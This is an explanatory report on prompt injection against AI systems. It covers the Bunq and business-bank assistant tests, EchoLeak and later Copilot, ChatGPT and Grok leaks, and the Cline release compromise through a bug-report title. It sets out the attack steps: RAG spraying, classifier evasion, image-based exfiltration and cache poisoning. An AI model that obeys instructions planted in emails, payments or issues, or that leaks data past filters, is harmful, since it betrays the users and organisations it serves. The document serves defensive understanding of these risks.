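# Cybersecurity risks of rapid AI adoption, including attacks written in ordinary language

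## How an AI system can be attacked with ordinary text

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, a program that continues text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. The attacker gets untrusted text into the model's input, and the model follows it as an instruction. The attack needs no malicious program or stolen password. An email, a web page, a CV or the description line of a bank transfer can carry it. Security specialists have known of the problem since 2022. Its reach has grown because organisations and individuals keep connecting models to mail, files, code, browsers and payments, often before working out how to secure the connection.

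### From text to action

In a bank's chat assistant, for example, an ordinary program surrounds the model. When a customer types a question, the program assembles one long text, called the context. It begins with the developer's standing instructions, which cover the assistant's purpose, its tone and what it should refuse. The customer's question comes next, followed by anything the program has retrieved to help answer it, such as transaction records or help pages.

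In 2022 developers combined their instructions with a user's text by joining the two strings. The programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, showed that anyone could build a translation service by pasting a user's sentence after a fixed line asking for a translation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how later systems use special markers to divide the context into roles: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and material from outside. The developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and the model should use outside material as information without following any instructions in it. However, the model still receives all of this text as one continuous run of tokens, and it follows these priorities only as far as it has been trained to.

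A model by itself produces only text, but tools let that text trigger actions. A tool is a function such as sending mail, reading a file or running a command, and the developer lists the available tools in the context. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, the surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An agent is a model working in this loop, taking several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The surrounding program runs each function with the permissions that the user or the company gave it, regardless of who wrote the text that prompted the request.

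### A transfer of two cents

Bunq is a Dutch online bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, April 2026), written for the security company Blue41, describes a test in which a €0.02 payment could change what the bank's assistant told a customer. The tester put instructions in the payment's description field, which the sender of any transfer can fill in. The attack needed nothing more from the tester and took effect when the customer asked the assistant an everyday question.

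| Step | Who wrote the text | Whose privileges |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger sends €0.02 with instructions in the description field | The stranger | The stranger's own; anyone may send a payment |
| The customer asks the assistant to show recent transactions | The customer | The customer's login |
| The bank's software fetches the records and adds them to the context | The bank, except for the descriptions that senders supplied | The customer's right to see the account, which the software exercises |
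| The model writes its answer | The model, along lines the stranger set | The bank's: its app, its name and its access to real account details |
| The customer reads a request to confirm their identity again | The model, as before | The customer's, if they comply |

The result was a phishing message, a fake request designed to collect login details, that appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention real transactions. An ordinary phishing email has to imitate the bank from outside, with a suspicious address and no access to account details. Customers also have reason to believe what they read in the app. Five weeks earlier, bunq had published *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026), a press release on its own survey.

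Bunq's filters flagged a crude injection with high confidence, but the testers worded theirs to look like transaction data on its own. The injection became dangerous only when the assistant retrieved it and used it to write an answer.

Blue41 sells software that monitors AI agents, so it has an interest in concluding that filters are not enough. Its account leaves out the wording of the payment and the share of attempts that worked. Blue41 describes a controlled demonstration and does not report that any customer lost money. It says that it and the bank confirmed together that the repairs worked. A later version from Blue41 leaves out the bank's name.

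Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) provides independent support. It describes the security firm's tests of the AI assistant at its own business bank, which it does not name. The assistant could take actions, such as adding a payee, as well as answer questions. The testers hid instructions and web-page code in an invoice, as white text on a white background, and in the references of two one-cent transfers. When the assistant repeated the code in its answer, the customer's browser ran it inside the logged-in banking session. In the transfer attack, the testers helped by repeating part of the instructions in the question they typed. They reported the flaw on 13 July 2026, and the bank had fixed it by 15 July.

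### Injection and jailbreaking

The Bunq test used indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in something the system will read, without talking to the system directly. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction to the system. For example, in September 2022 a recruitment company set up a Twitter bot that used the model GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Willison recorded that strangers immediately began replying with new instructions, and one got the bot to threaten the president.

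A jailbreak differs from prompt injection in that the user is trying to make a model break its developer's rules. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who talks a chatbot into providing a recipe for napalm. The user gets the answer they wanted, and the vendor is embarrassed. In prompt injection, the user is the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, December 2025) describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cybersecurity. In his example, one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. The recruiter may never see that text. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to prevent this, because approving a candidate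 is a harmless request, and the problem is that it came from the candidate instead of the recruiter.

In definitions from March 2024, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. However, Pillar Security, a vendor, points out that two standard reference lists of attacks, from the organisations OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. A product advertised as "prompt injection protection" may therefore guard against prompt injection in Willison's sense, jailbreaking, or both.

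Several people can claim credit for discovering or naming prompt injection in 2022. The company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI, the maker of GPT-3, on 3 May, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Ten days later, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva wrote of "a prompt-injection attack". After the researcher Riley Goodside posted examples, Willison proposed the same name on 12 September in an article that made it familiar. Willison (2025) has since credited the earlier tweet.

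### Why the database comparison misleads

The name is an analogy with SQL injection, a flaw that has troubled websites for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language in which programs put questions to a database. Suppose a bank's website looks up a balance by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor typed as a name:

```
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + name + "'"
```

If the visitor types Susan, the database receives a sensible question. But only a quotation mark shows where the name ends, and a visitor can type a quotation mark too. Whatever comes after it falls outside the name, and the database reads it as part of the command. Attackers have copied and altered whole databases this way. The cure is a parameterised query:

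```
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = ?"
database.execute(query, [name])
```

The program now sends the command and the name to the database separately. The question mark in the command marks where the name goes, and the database treats the name only as a value to compare with its records. A "name" full of quotation marks and commands matches no account, and the commands in it don't run, so nobody has to guess whether the input looks dangerous.

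Willison at first hoped for the same fix, a way to give a model its instructions and data separately. One variant of GPT-3 already accepted them that way, but injections in the data still worked. By April 2023 he considered such a fix extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing design of language models.

The reason, according to David C, is that a database handles commands and values differently, while a language model handles all text the same way, by predicting the next token. An instruction works by making a compliant continuation likely, and a sentence in a payment description can have that effect just as a sentence from the developer can. Developers may train the model to prioritize some passages, mark others as data, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying model does not make, and David C concludes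 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

Ye and colleagues offer some direct evidence. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. During training they wrapped identical passages in different role markers, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker. They then labelled text that sounded like a user as coming from a tool. In three of the models, the classifiers still gave it a 79 to 88 per cent chance of being the user's. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where this confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

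The same paper shows that some injections fail despite the missing boundary. The researchers asked agents to summarise a web page containing a hidden, plainly worded command to upload a file of secrets. One model complied in 26 per cent of attempts, and the others in 2 per cent or less. Ye and colleagues suspect that models have mostly memorised familiar attacks, which would leave them vulnerable to attacks worded in new ways.

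*ASIDE* (2025) describes an attempt to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and ASIDE rotates those numbers for every token that counts as data, so the same word enters the network in one form as an instruction and in another as data. The researchers trained their models on about 52,000 ordinary examples and no attacks, to isolate the effect of the design. Models in common use do not distinguish instructions from data, but this need not be true of every model. Even with ASIDE, the network has to learn what the rotation means, whereas a database separates commands from data by fixed rules. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists structural separation as an open research direction and concludes that the labels now in use create no hard security boundary.

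### The confused deputy

David C would rather borrow a different idea from older computer security, the confused deputy. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges tricks it into using them on their behalf. The term comes from the engineer Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in the system directory, because it kept usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the notes, and the compiler overwrote it.

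The compiler had the right to access that file, but the customer did not. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from both the customer and the company and could not keep the two apart. He proposed giving a program each permission together with the specific file it applies to, so that a customer's request could use only the customer's rights.

Bunq's assistant fits this pattern. The bank had authorized it to speak to customers, and the customer had authorized it to read the account. A stranger with neither permission was able to use both through a line of text. David C argues that programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so it makes more sense to ask how much damage a confused model could do. He assumes that anyone whose text reaches the model may gain the use of every tool connected to it. He therefore relies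 mainly on fixed safeguards outside the model, and on a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is a strict form of least privilege, the principle that each component gets only the access its task requires. The rule is awkward for a bank to follow, because an assistant that lists payments must read both text written by strangers and the customer's private records to produce a single answer.

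An AI assistant can also misuse its authority without any injected text. In mid-2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking the AI support assistant of Meta, Instagram's owner, to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, which let them reset the password. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the defaced accounts included that of the Obama White House. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the exposure to a failure to verify email addresses during the reset. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) found that the abuse had gone on for months and affected accounts without two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection, and his own definition supports this, because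 the attackers made a plain request where users normally make them. Checking that the new address belonged to the account's owner would have stopped them, however easy the model was to persuade.

### Three conditions for stealing data

An attacker who wants to steal data, not just mislead, needs more from the system. Willison names three conditions that together allow exfiltration, or moving data to a place the attacker controls: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside. Being able to show an image from the web can be enough to meet the third condition, because the image's address can contain the stolen data, which the customer's device sends when it loads the picture. A link can send data the same way, but only once somebody clicks on it.

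Bunq's assistant clearly met the first two conditions, since it had access to account records and read payment descriptions written by strangers. It met the third at least partly. Vissers and Van hamme do not describe the assistant sending data out by itself, but the remedies they discussed with the bank included limits on outbound links. In the attack they demonstrated, the customer would have sent out the secret by responding to a false request. At the bank Positive Security tested, the third condition held in full, because code in the assistant's answer could contact an outside server directly, and in the test it sent out the user's email address.

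Willison observes that vendors have usually repaired such flaws by blocking the route by which stolen data leaves the system. This is a reasonable fix that can stop a theft even when the injection succeeds. It gives less protection against false messages to the customer, and none against an agent whose tools can do harm without sending data out.

### How adoption widens the attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put data in or take data out. Connecting a model to a system enlarges the attack surface even if nothing else changes. For example, a payment description used to be a note that could at worst confuse the recipient. Once an assistant reads it, it becomes input to a program that may act on it. The same is true of support messages, merchant names and uploaded documents. Agents that keep a memory between sessions can also be attacked more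 slowly. Chu (2026) explains in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a document read today can alter the stored memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later.

An AI system's privileges tend to grow after launch. IT Finanzmagazin's *Finom lässt Claude und ChatGPT ins Geschäftskonto schauen* (2026) reports that Finom, a provider of business accounts, has let customers connect those accounts to the AI assistants Claude and ChatGPT since October 2026. The assistants have read-only access for now, but the company plans to add actions that the user approves. The bank does not always decide whether an AI system gets access. Hale (2026) reports in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* that US banks have found such agents in customers' accounts, so even a bank that offers no assistant may have to deal with one.

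Finom's arrangement also involves another company, because the customer's AI provider processes the account data. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching outside tools to models. Each attached tool becomes part of the system's supply chain, meaning the outside software, add-ons and services it depends on. Chu warns that a malicious tool server can hide instructions in the description of its own tool, which the model reads before using the tool. Willison worries about tools that are safe enough alone but risky in combination. If a user installs one tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages, the two together may create the conditions for theft, and no single vendor is in a position to notice.

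Finally, the new code that connects all this can bring back mistakes that web developers learned to avoid long ago. David C fears a wave of breaches if developers build AI into most applications without planning for injection. At the bank that Positive Security tested, the flaw was cross-site scripting, one of the oldest on the web, in which a web page runs a stranger's text as program code. The payment system blocked the characters that such code needs, but the testers spelled them out in words and the model turned them back into characters. They had first got code to run within two minutes of opening the chatbot. Few outsiders could have tried, because testing the assistant required a business account at the bank.

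## EchoLeak: an email that could make an office assistant leak files

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, including Word, Outlook and Teams. Only an organisation's own staff can put questions to Copilot, but an outsider who had just an employee's email address could get internal data out of it by sending one email. Researchers at Aim Security, a company that sold protection for AI systems, found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft, which finished fixing it in May. The details became public on 11 June. The public catalogue of software flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711.

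Most of what outsiders know about how EchoLeak works comes from Aim. Ravia (2025), who leads Aim's research team, gives the team's account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) worked from public material. They organised Aim's evidence but did not rerun the attack to test it.

### How a stranger's mail reaches the model

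A language model has learned nothing about a particular company's projects or staff rules, so when an employee asks Copilot a question, the program around the model first searches the company's data for relevant material and adds it to the context. Engineers call this step retrieval and the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal web pages and Teams chats. Because anyone can send mail to the mailbox, a stranger can add text to the data Copilot searches.

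Many retrieval systems search by meaning. A separate model, the embedder, turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages about similar things get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

```
similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)
```

Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for a passage. The division removes the effect of the lists' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the lists point the same way, and lower scores mean the question and passage have less in common. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, and Ravia uses this description as a simplifying assumption.

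A short email on one subject would match few questions, so the search system might never pass it to the model. Aim's researchers wrote a long email, expecting the system to split it into chunks and index each one separately. They divided it into sections on different office subjects, such as taking leave or onboarding new staff, and repeated their instructions in each. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". If an employee later asked about leave, the system could add the stranger's email to the model's context alongside the company's own documents, even if the employee had never opened the email.

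In Aim's test this was enough for Copilot to fetch the email in answer to questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no rate. The team also considered a subtler way to spread copies of one text across many subjects, by altering some of the characters. With one of OpenAI's embedders, the similarity between a text and its altered copy could fall to 0.7, lower than the score for the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". The team could not apply this to Copilot because it did not know which embedder Microsoft used.

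Ordinary mail security had little to detect because the message was plain text with no malicious attachment. The right protection here was least privilege. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot never used mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. Instead, Copilot put outside mail and internal project information in the same context.

### From the context to the attacker's server

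Microsoft screened incoming text for injections with a classifier called XPIA (short for cross-prompt injection attack), which should have stopped the mail before the model received it. Aim's researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient. The mail never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot, so it resembled ordinary office mail, which is full of requests to look something up and pass it on. Ravia considers such mail inherently difficult, but not impossible, to detect, and says developers lack good collections of real injections for training a classifier.

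The model then followed the instructions to pick the most sensitive item in its context and write it into a web address. No protection applied at this step. Copilot was allowed to read the company's documents and the sender was not, but the sender's text could direct what Copilot did with them. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", and it is another case of the confused deputy problem.

The context held the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had fetched for the question, and details such as the user's name. Reddy and Gujral write that an email could force Copilot to access internal files. Ravia claims more narrowly that the attack could take any data in the context. If Ravia is right, the employee's own questions largely determined what data the attack could take.

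The attacker still had to get the data out. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that an app converts into formatted text, links and pictures. Because a link's address can carry stolen data, Microsoft used a filter to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. But Markdown allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed those that keep the address apart from the link's text. This gap alone was enough for the attack to work if the employee clicked the link.

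Pictures load automatically, so using one instead of a link removed the need for a click, and the filter had the same gap for pictures. Microsoft had one more protection, a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load things. It blocked the attacker's own domain, but most of the permitted domains belonged to Microsoft services, some of which fetch content from other web addresses on request. Aim's researchers first found such a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams without that condition. The browser requested the picture from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams fetched it from the attacker's server in a second request that the policy didn't cover.

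Copilot also cites sources for its answers, which might have exposed the email. The email contained a request not to refer to it, with compliance given as the reason, and Copilot did not cite it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

The link filter and the list of domains failed for reasons that have little to do with language models, and engineers can fix such flaws once they know about them. The model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email is harder to remove, and it remained after the repair.

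### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, starting by April and finishing in May, about four months after the report. In an advisory reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), it told customers that the flaw was "already fully mitigated" and that they did not need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral mention two changes but give no source for either. Microsoft reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. It is also said to have begun removing embedded images, and the kind of link its filter had missed, from incoming outside content. The first change restores the separation between messages from staff and outsiders, but Copilot may then ignore a supplier's email that an employee needs.

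Reddy and Gujral also rate eight possible defences against each step of the attack. They expect strict limits on where pictures may come from, or a person's approval before Copilot uses outside content, to prevent theft without a click. They do not expect labels on untrusted text to prevent it. These ratings are theoretical. One passage refers to "our tests", but Reddy and Gujral state elsewhere that they ran no experiments. In their table, they also rate separating inside from outside sources as failing to prevent theft without a click, although they argue in the text that this separation would have defeated EchoLeak.

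Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and called it critical. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Under both scores, an outsider can exploit the flaw over the network without an account or any action by the victim. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the catalogue entry, breaks Microsoft's score down into a high loss of confidentiality, a low loss of integrity (meaning that an attacker could alter little) and no loss of availability. These scores reflect how easy and how damaging an attack would be, but don't estimate how likely anyone is to try it.

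No customer is known to have lost data. The advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers.

### Whether it was the first

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability in his headline and summary, but his full claim is narrower. He means that it is the first known vulnerability to affect a widely used generative AI product, depend at its core on an AI weakness, need no particular behaviour from the user and put no restriction on which data the attacker can take. He argues that in earlier attacks, either the user had to point the chatbot at a malicious page or file, or the attacker could take only certain data.

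Willison (2025) was less impressed in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. He called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products", and it meets the three conditions for data theft that he had been warning about.

One of those earlier cases involved Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a 2024 report by the security blogger Embrace The Red, describes a picture containing instructions. When a user asked Grok to analyse the picture, Grok sent the user's details to an outside server. Three volunteers reproduced the leak at the first attempt.

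Ravia's narrow claim still holds, because the Grok user had to supply the picture. Reddy and Gujral make the broader claim that EchoLeak was the first known case of attackers' text causing "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system", but that had already happened in the Grok test. Aim mainly added a way to deliver the attack without the victim having to show the assistant anything, because the assistant's own search fetched it.

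### Later findings in Copilot, ChatGPT and Grok

In EchoLeak, the employee's browser sent the data out, but an agent that can open web pages can send data out itself. In June 2025, the month EchoLeak became public, researchers reported ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the agent's servers, so a company monitoring its own browsers and computers might have found no trace of it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, fixed the flaw in early August.

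Researchers kept finding ways into Microsoft's office assistant. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email its own user without approval. These emails could contain external images that leaked data when the user opened the message, including links for downloading the user's files. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), a June 2026 report for the security company Varonis, describes how an attacker could take emails, login codes and meeting details from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The victim had to click once on a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, which security filters were unlikely to flag, according to The Next Web.

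In August, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), written for Rubrik, another security company, described an attack that went further than EchoLeak by giving the attacker a live channel into a user's conversation with Copilot. The channel opened when the user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker could then send Copilot requests, read its replies and decide what to ask next. In the demonstration, this exposed the user's Microsoft 365 data one request at a time. An attacker using EchoLeak couldn't change the instructions after sending the email and got whatever happened to be in Copilot's context, but a live channel lets the attacker search for specific data.

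A different Copilot finding received more attention that month. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link that opened Copilot with the attacker's request already filled in and ran it immediately, as if the user had typed it. Copilot could then search connected services such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, and send out the results by opening a web address that contained them. In one test it retrieved the text of an email with a password in it. Through a separate indirect injection flaw, a web page prepared by an attacker could place instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked Copilot to summarise the page. The instructions remained there even after the user changed their password.

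Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis had seen no evidence of real attacks.

Some news reports named the wrong Copilot product. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) attributed the password leak to "Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprise", and SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) repeated this. But Varonis names Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and the United Nations University (UNU) also lists only that version as affected. SearchLeak and ChatMate are the relevant findings for users of the office product.

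Two days after the CoSnitch patch, Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) described a working attack on Grok. The user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains encrypted text and the means to decrypt it. A filter scanning the page finds only scrambled characters, but Grok can run code and decrypts the text. The attacker's instructions then appear in the context as the output of Grok's own code, which Adversa argues the model gives more weight than text from a web page. In the demonstration, the instructions made Grok build a supposed decryption key from the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and every prompt in the conversation. Grok then opened an address containing this "key" without warning the user or asking for approval.

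Adversa counts this as zero-click because summarising a page is normal use. It would not meet Ravia's stricter standard because the user has to choose the attacker's page.

Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June. The company acknowledged the report but gave no date for a repair, and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, eleven weeks after the report. Adversa published the next day and withheld the working text. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison passed on a similar account from 2024, in which a researcher complained that xAI had closed all his reports as "Informational". By contrast, Adversa's jailbreak of Google's Gemini, which used the same encryption trick, became much less successful between June and August, although Adversa cannot tell which change was responsible.

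On 3 December 2026, the team that discovered EchoLeak, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, published three new zero-click attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Each began with an email that could sit unread until the user asked Copilot for something legitimate. According to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), data could leave through a picture's address, a link to a saved file, or program code. Microsoft had promised in its documentation that its isolated sandbox would block outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

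Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that the picture route passed through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing was on the list of permitted picture sources that Ravia had published in 2025. Eighteen months after EchoLeak, a stranger's email could still enter the context and direct the model, and a trusted Microsoft service could still pass the data on. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the team's verdict that "too little progress has been made". If the repair had removed the underlying weakness, the same team should have found less, although repeated discoveries like this also partly reflect how hard people are looking at Copilot, an obvious target.

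### Exposure and harm

These attacks are all demonstrations by researchers, most of whom work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. Nobody has reported a victim of EchoLeak, CoSnitch or ReLeak. Headlines can be misleading about this. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but the "hackers" were Cato's own researchers and Microsoft had already closed the attack routes.

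Still, a demonstration against a live product is good evidence of exposure. Aim showed that Microsoft's protections, all running together, failed against an outsider with an email account. Microsoft accepted the finding, gave it a higher severity score than the national database did, and took months to fix it. Ravia adds that, as far as his team knows, customers' administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. If so, many organisations were open to it from at least January to May 2025, since Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

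The demonstrations do not show how likely the exposure was to lead to harm. Aim published no success rate. In a real mailbox, Copilot might fill its context with some of the thousands of genuine messages instead of the attacker's email, and the employee may ask only about things of no value to a thief. A criminal may also have easier options, such as a fake login page, which requires no knowledge of how Copilot searches a mailbox and collects a password that opens the whole account.

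The absence of known victims is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a victim would have had little to notice. In EchoLeak, the sign was an image that failed to load. In CoSnitch, according to Varonis, the outgoing request looked like any other page request from Copilot. Microsoft could check much more easily, since EchoLeak's stolen data would have passed through its Teams servers. Its statement that no customer was affected is therefore meaningful evidence, but Microsoft also has the most to lose from a different answer, and outsiders don't have the logs to check it.

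## Cline: how an AI helper in a build system exposed a software release

The attacks on Copilot were demonstrations by researchers, but the attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, was real. On 17 February 2026 an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline, and people and automated systems downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. Cline's developers had been using a separate AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports from the public. The attacker probably got in by putting instructions for Claude in the title of a bug report.

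### Why a build pipeline has an AI agent in it

Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss software. A build pipeline automatically fetches the outside packages a program relies on, assembles the program, tests it and uploads the result for people to install. GitHub's service for this, GitHub Actions, runs jobs called workflows on temporary computers, at set times or in response to an event such as a new bug report.

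Uploading a release requires credentials. Cline publishes its command-line program through npm, a public registry of software packages, and its editor extension through two other registries, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. A registry identifies a publisher by a token, a long secret string, so anyone who has the token can publish under Cline's name. Computers set to update automatically then install the new version. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs.

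Anyone with a GitHub account can file a bug report, which GitHub calls an issue. Someone has to label each issue, check for duplicates and reply, and many projects now give this work to an AI agent. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files mentioning Claude Code Action, Anthropic's tool for running Claude in a pipeline.

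### From a bug report to the publishing tokens

Cline added Claude Code Action on 21 December 2025. By default, the tool responds only to people who can change the project's code, but Cline's developers opened it to everyone so it would handle all issues. A month earlier, the tool's documentation, claude-code-action's *Security* (2025), had marked this option "RISKY" and reserved it for workflows with "extremely limited permissions". Cline's workflow let the agent run commands, write and edit files, and fetch web pages. Sorting issues requires little more than reading and labelling them, so the agent had far more access than the principle of least privilege allows.

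The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) explains how an attacker could use a single issue to reach the publishing tokens. The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt, so an attacker could write a title that imitated an error message and told the agent to install a helper package before continuing. Installing a package can run a script bundled with it, which the agent has no chance to inspect first. Khan tested this on his own copy of the project with Claude Opus 4.5. The agent installed the package in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made.

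At this point the attacker's script could run on the workflow's temporary computer but could do little to Cline. The workflow had permission to read the code and edit issues, and the only secret the script could directly reach was the key for paid access to Claude. The attacker could get further through the cache, where workflows save downloaded packages so that later runs start faster. All workflows on a project's main branch share this cache. The sorting workflow could add packages to it but had no permission to replace existing ones.

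GitHub, however, removes the least recently used packages once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine packages, then save altered packages under the same names. Before 20 November 2025, GitHub removed packages only once every 24 hours, which made this much harder.

Cline's nightly workflow published a trial version at about 2 a.m. UTC and loaded its packages from the shared cache. Any altered packages in that cache would run on a computer that held the publishing tokens. These tokens could publish full releases as well as trial versions, because the two extension registries tie a token to the publisher, and Cline used one npm package for both kinds of release.

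### An unanswered report and a token that still worked

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

By then someone else had attacked Cline. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes recovering a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account called "glthub-actions", with an L in place of the first "i", had opened the issue on 28 January and closed it about five minutes later. The issue's title closely followed Khan's test wording. Khan had run his tests in a public copy of the project, so the attacker could find them 12 days before the blog post appeared.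 Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflow failed several times in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had published.

On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX tokens for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every token, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. The developers had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one.

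Someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later, as Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. It marked the bad version as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared, according to the advisory reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026).

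### Downloads and damage

The figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from StepSecurity. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026), written for the security company Endor Labs, gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours, which is consistent with StepSecurity's figure. The number of affected people is unknown, because one person or build system can download a package many times. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" that day in installations of OpenClaw, the program that the bad version installed.

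OpenClaw is a legitimate AI agent that runs on a user's own computer. Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and the command to install OpenClaw, so Cline's main program was unchanged. Likhith considers OpenClaw a dangerous payload because it has broad access to the computer and can run permanently in the background. But Plate points out that the bad version did not start this background service, and he thinks the attack had "more the character of a prank". Cline reports that nobody accessed user data.

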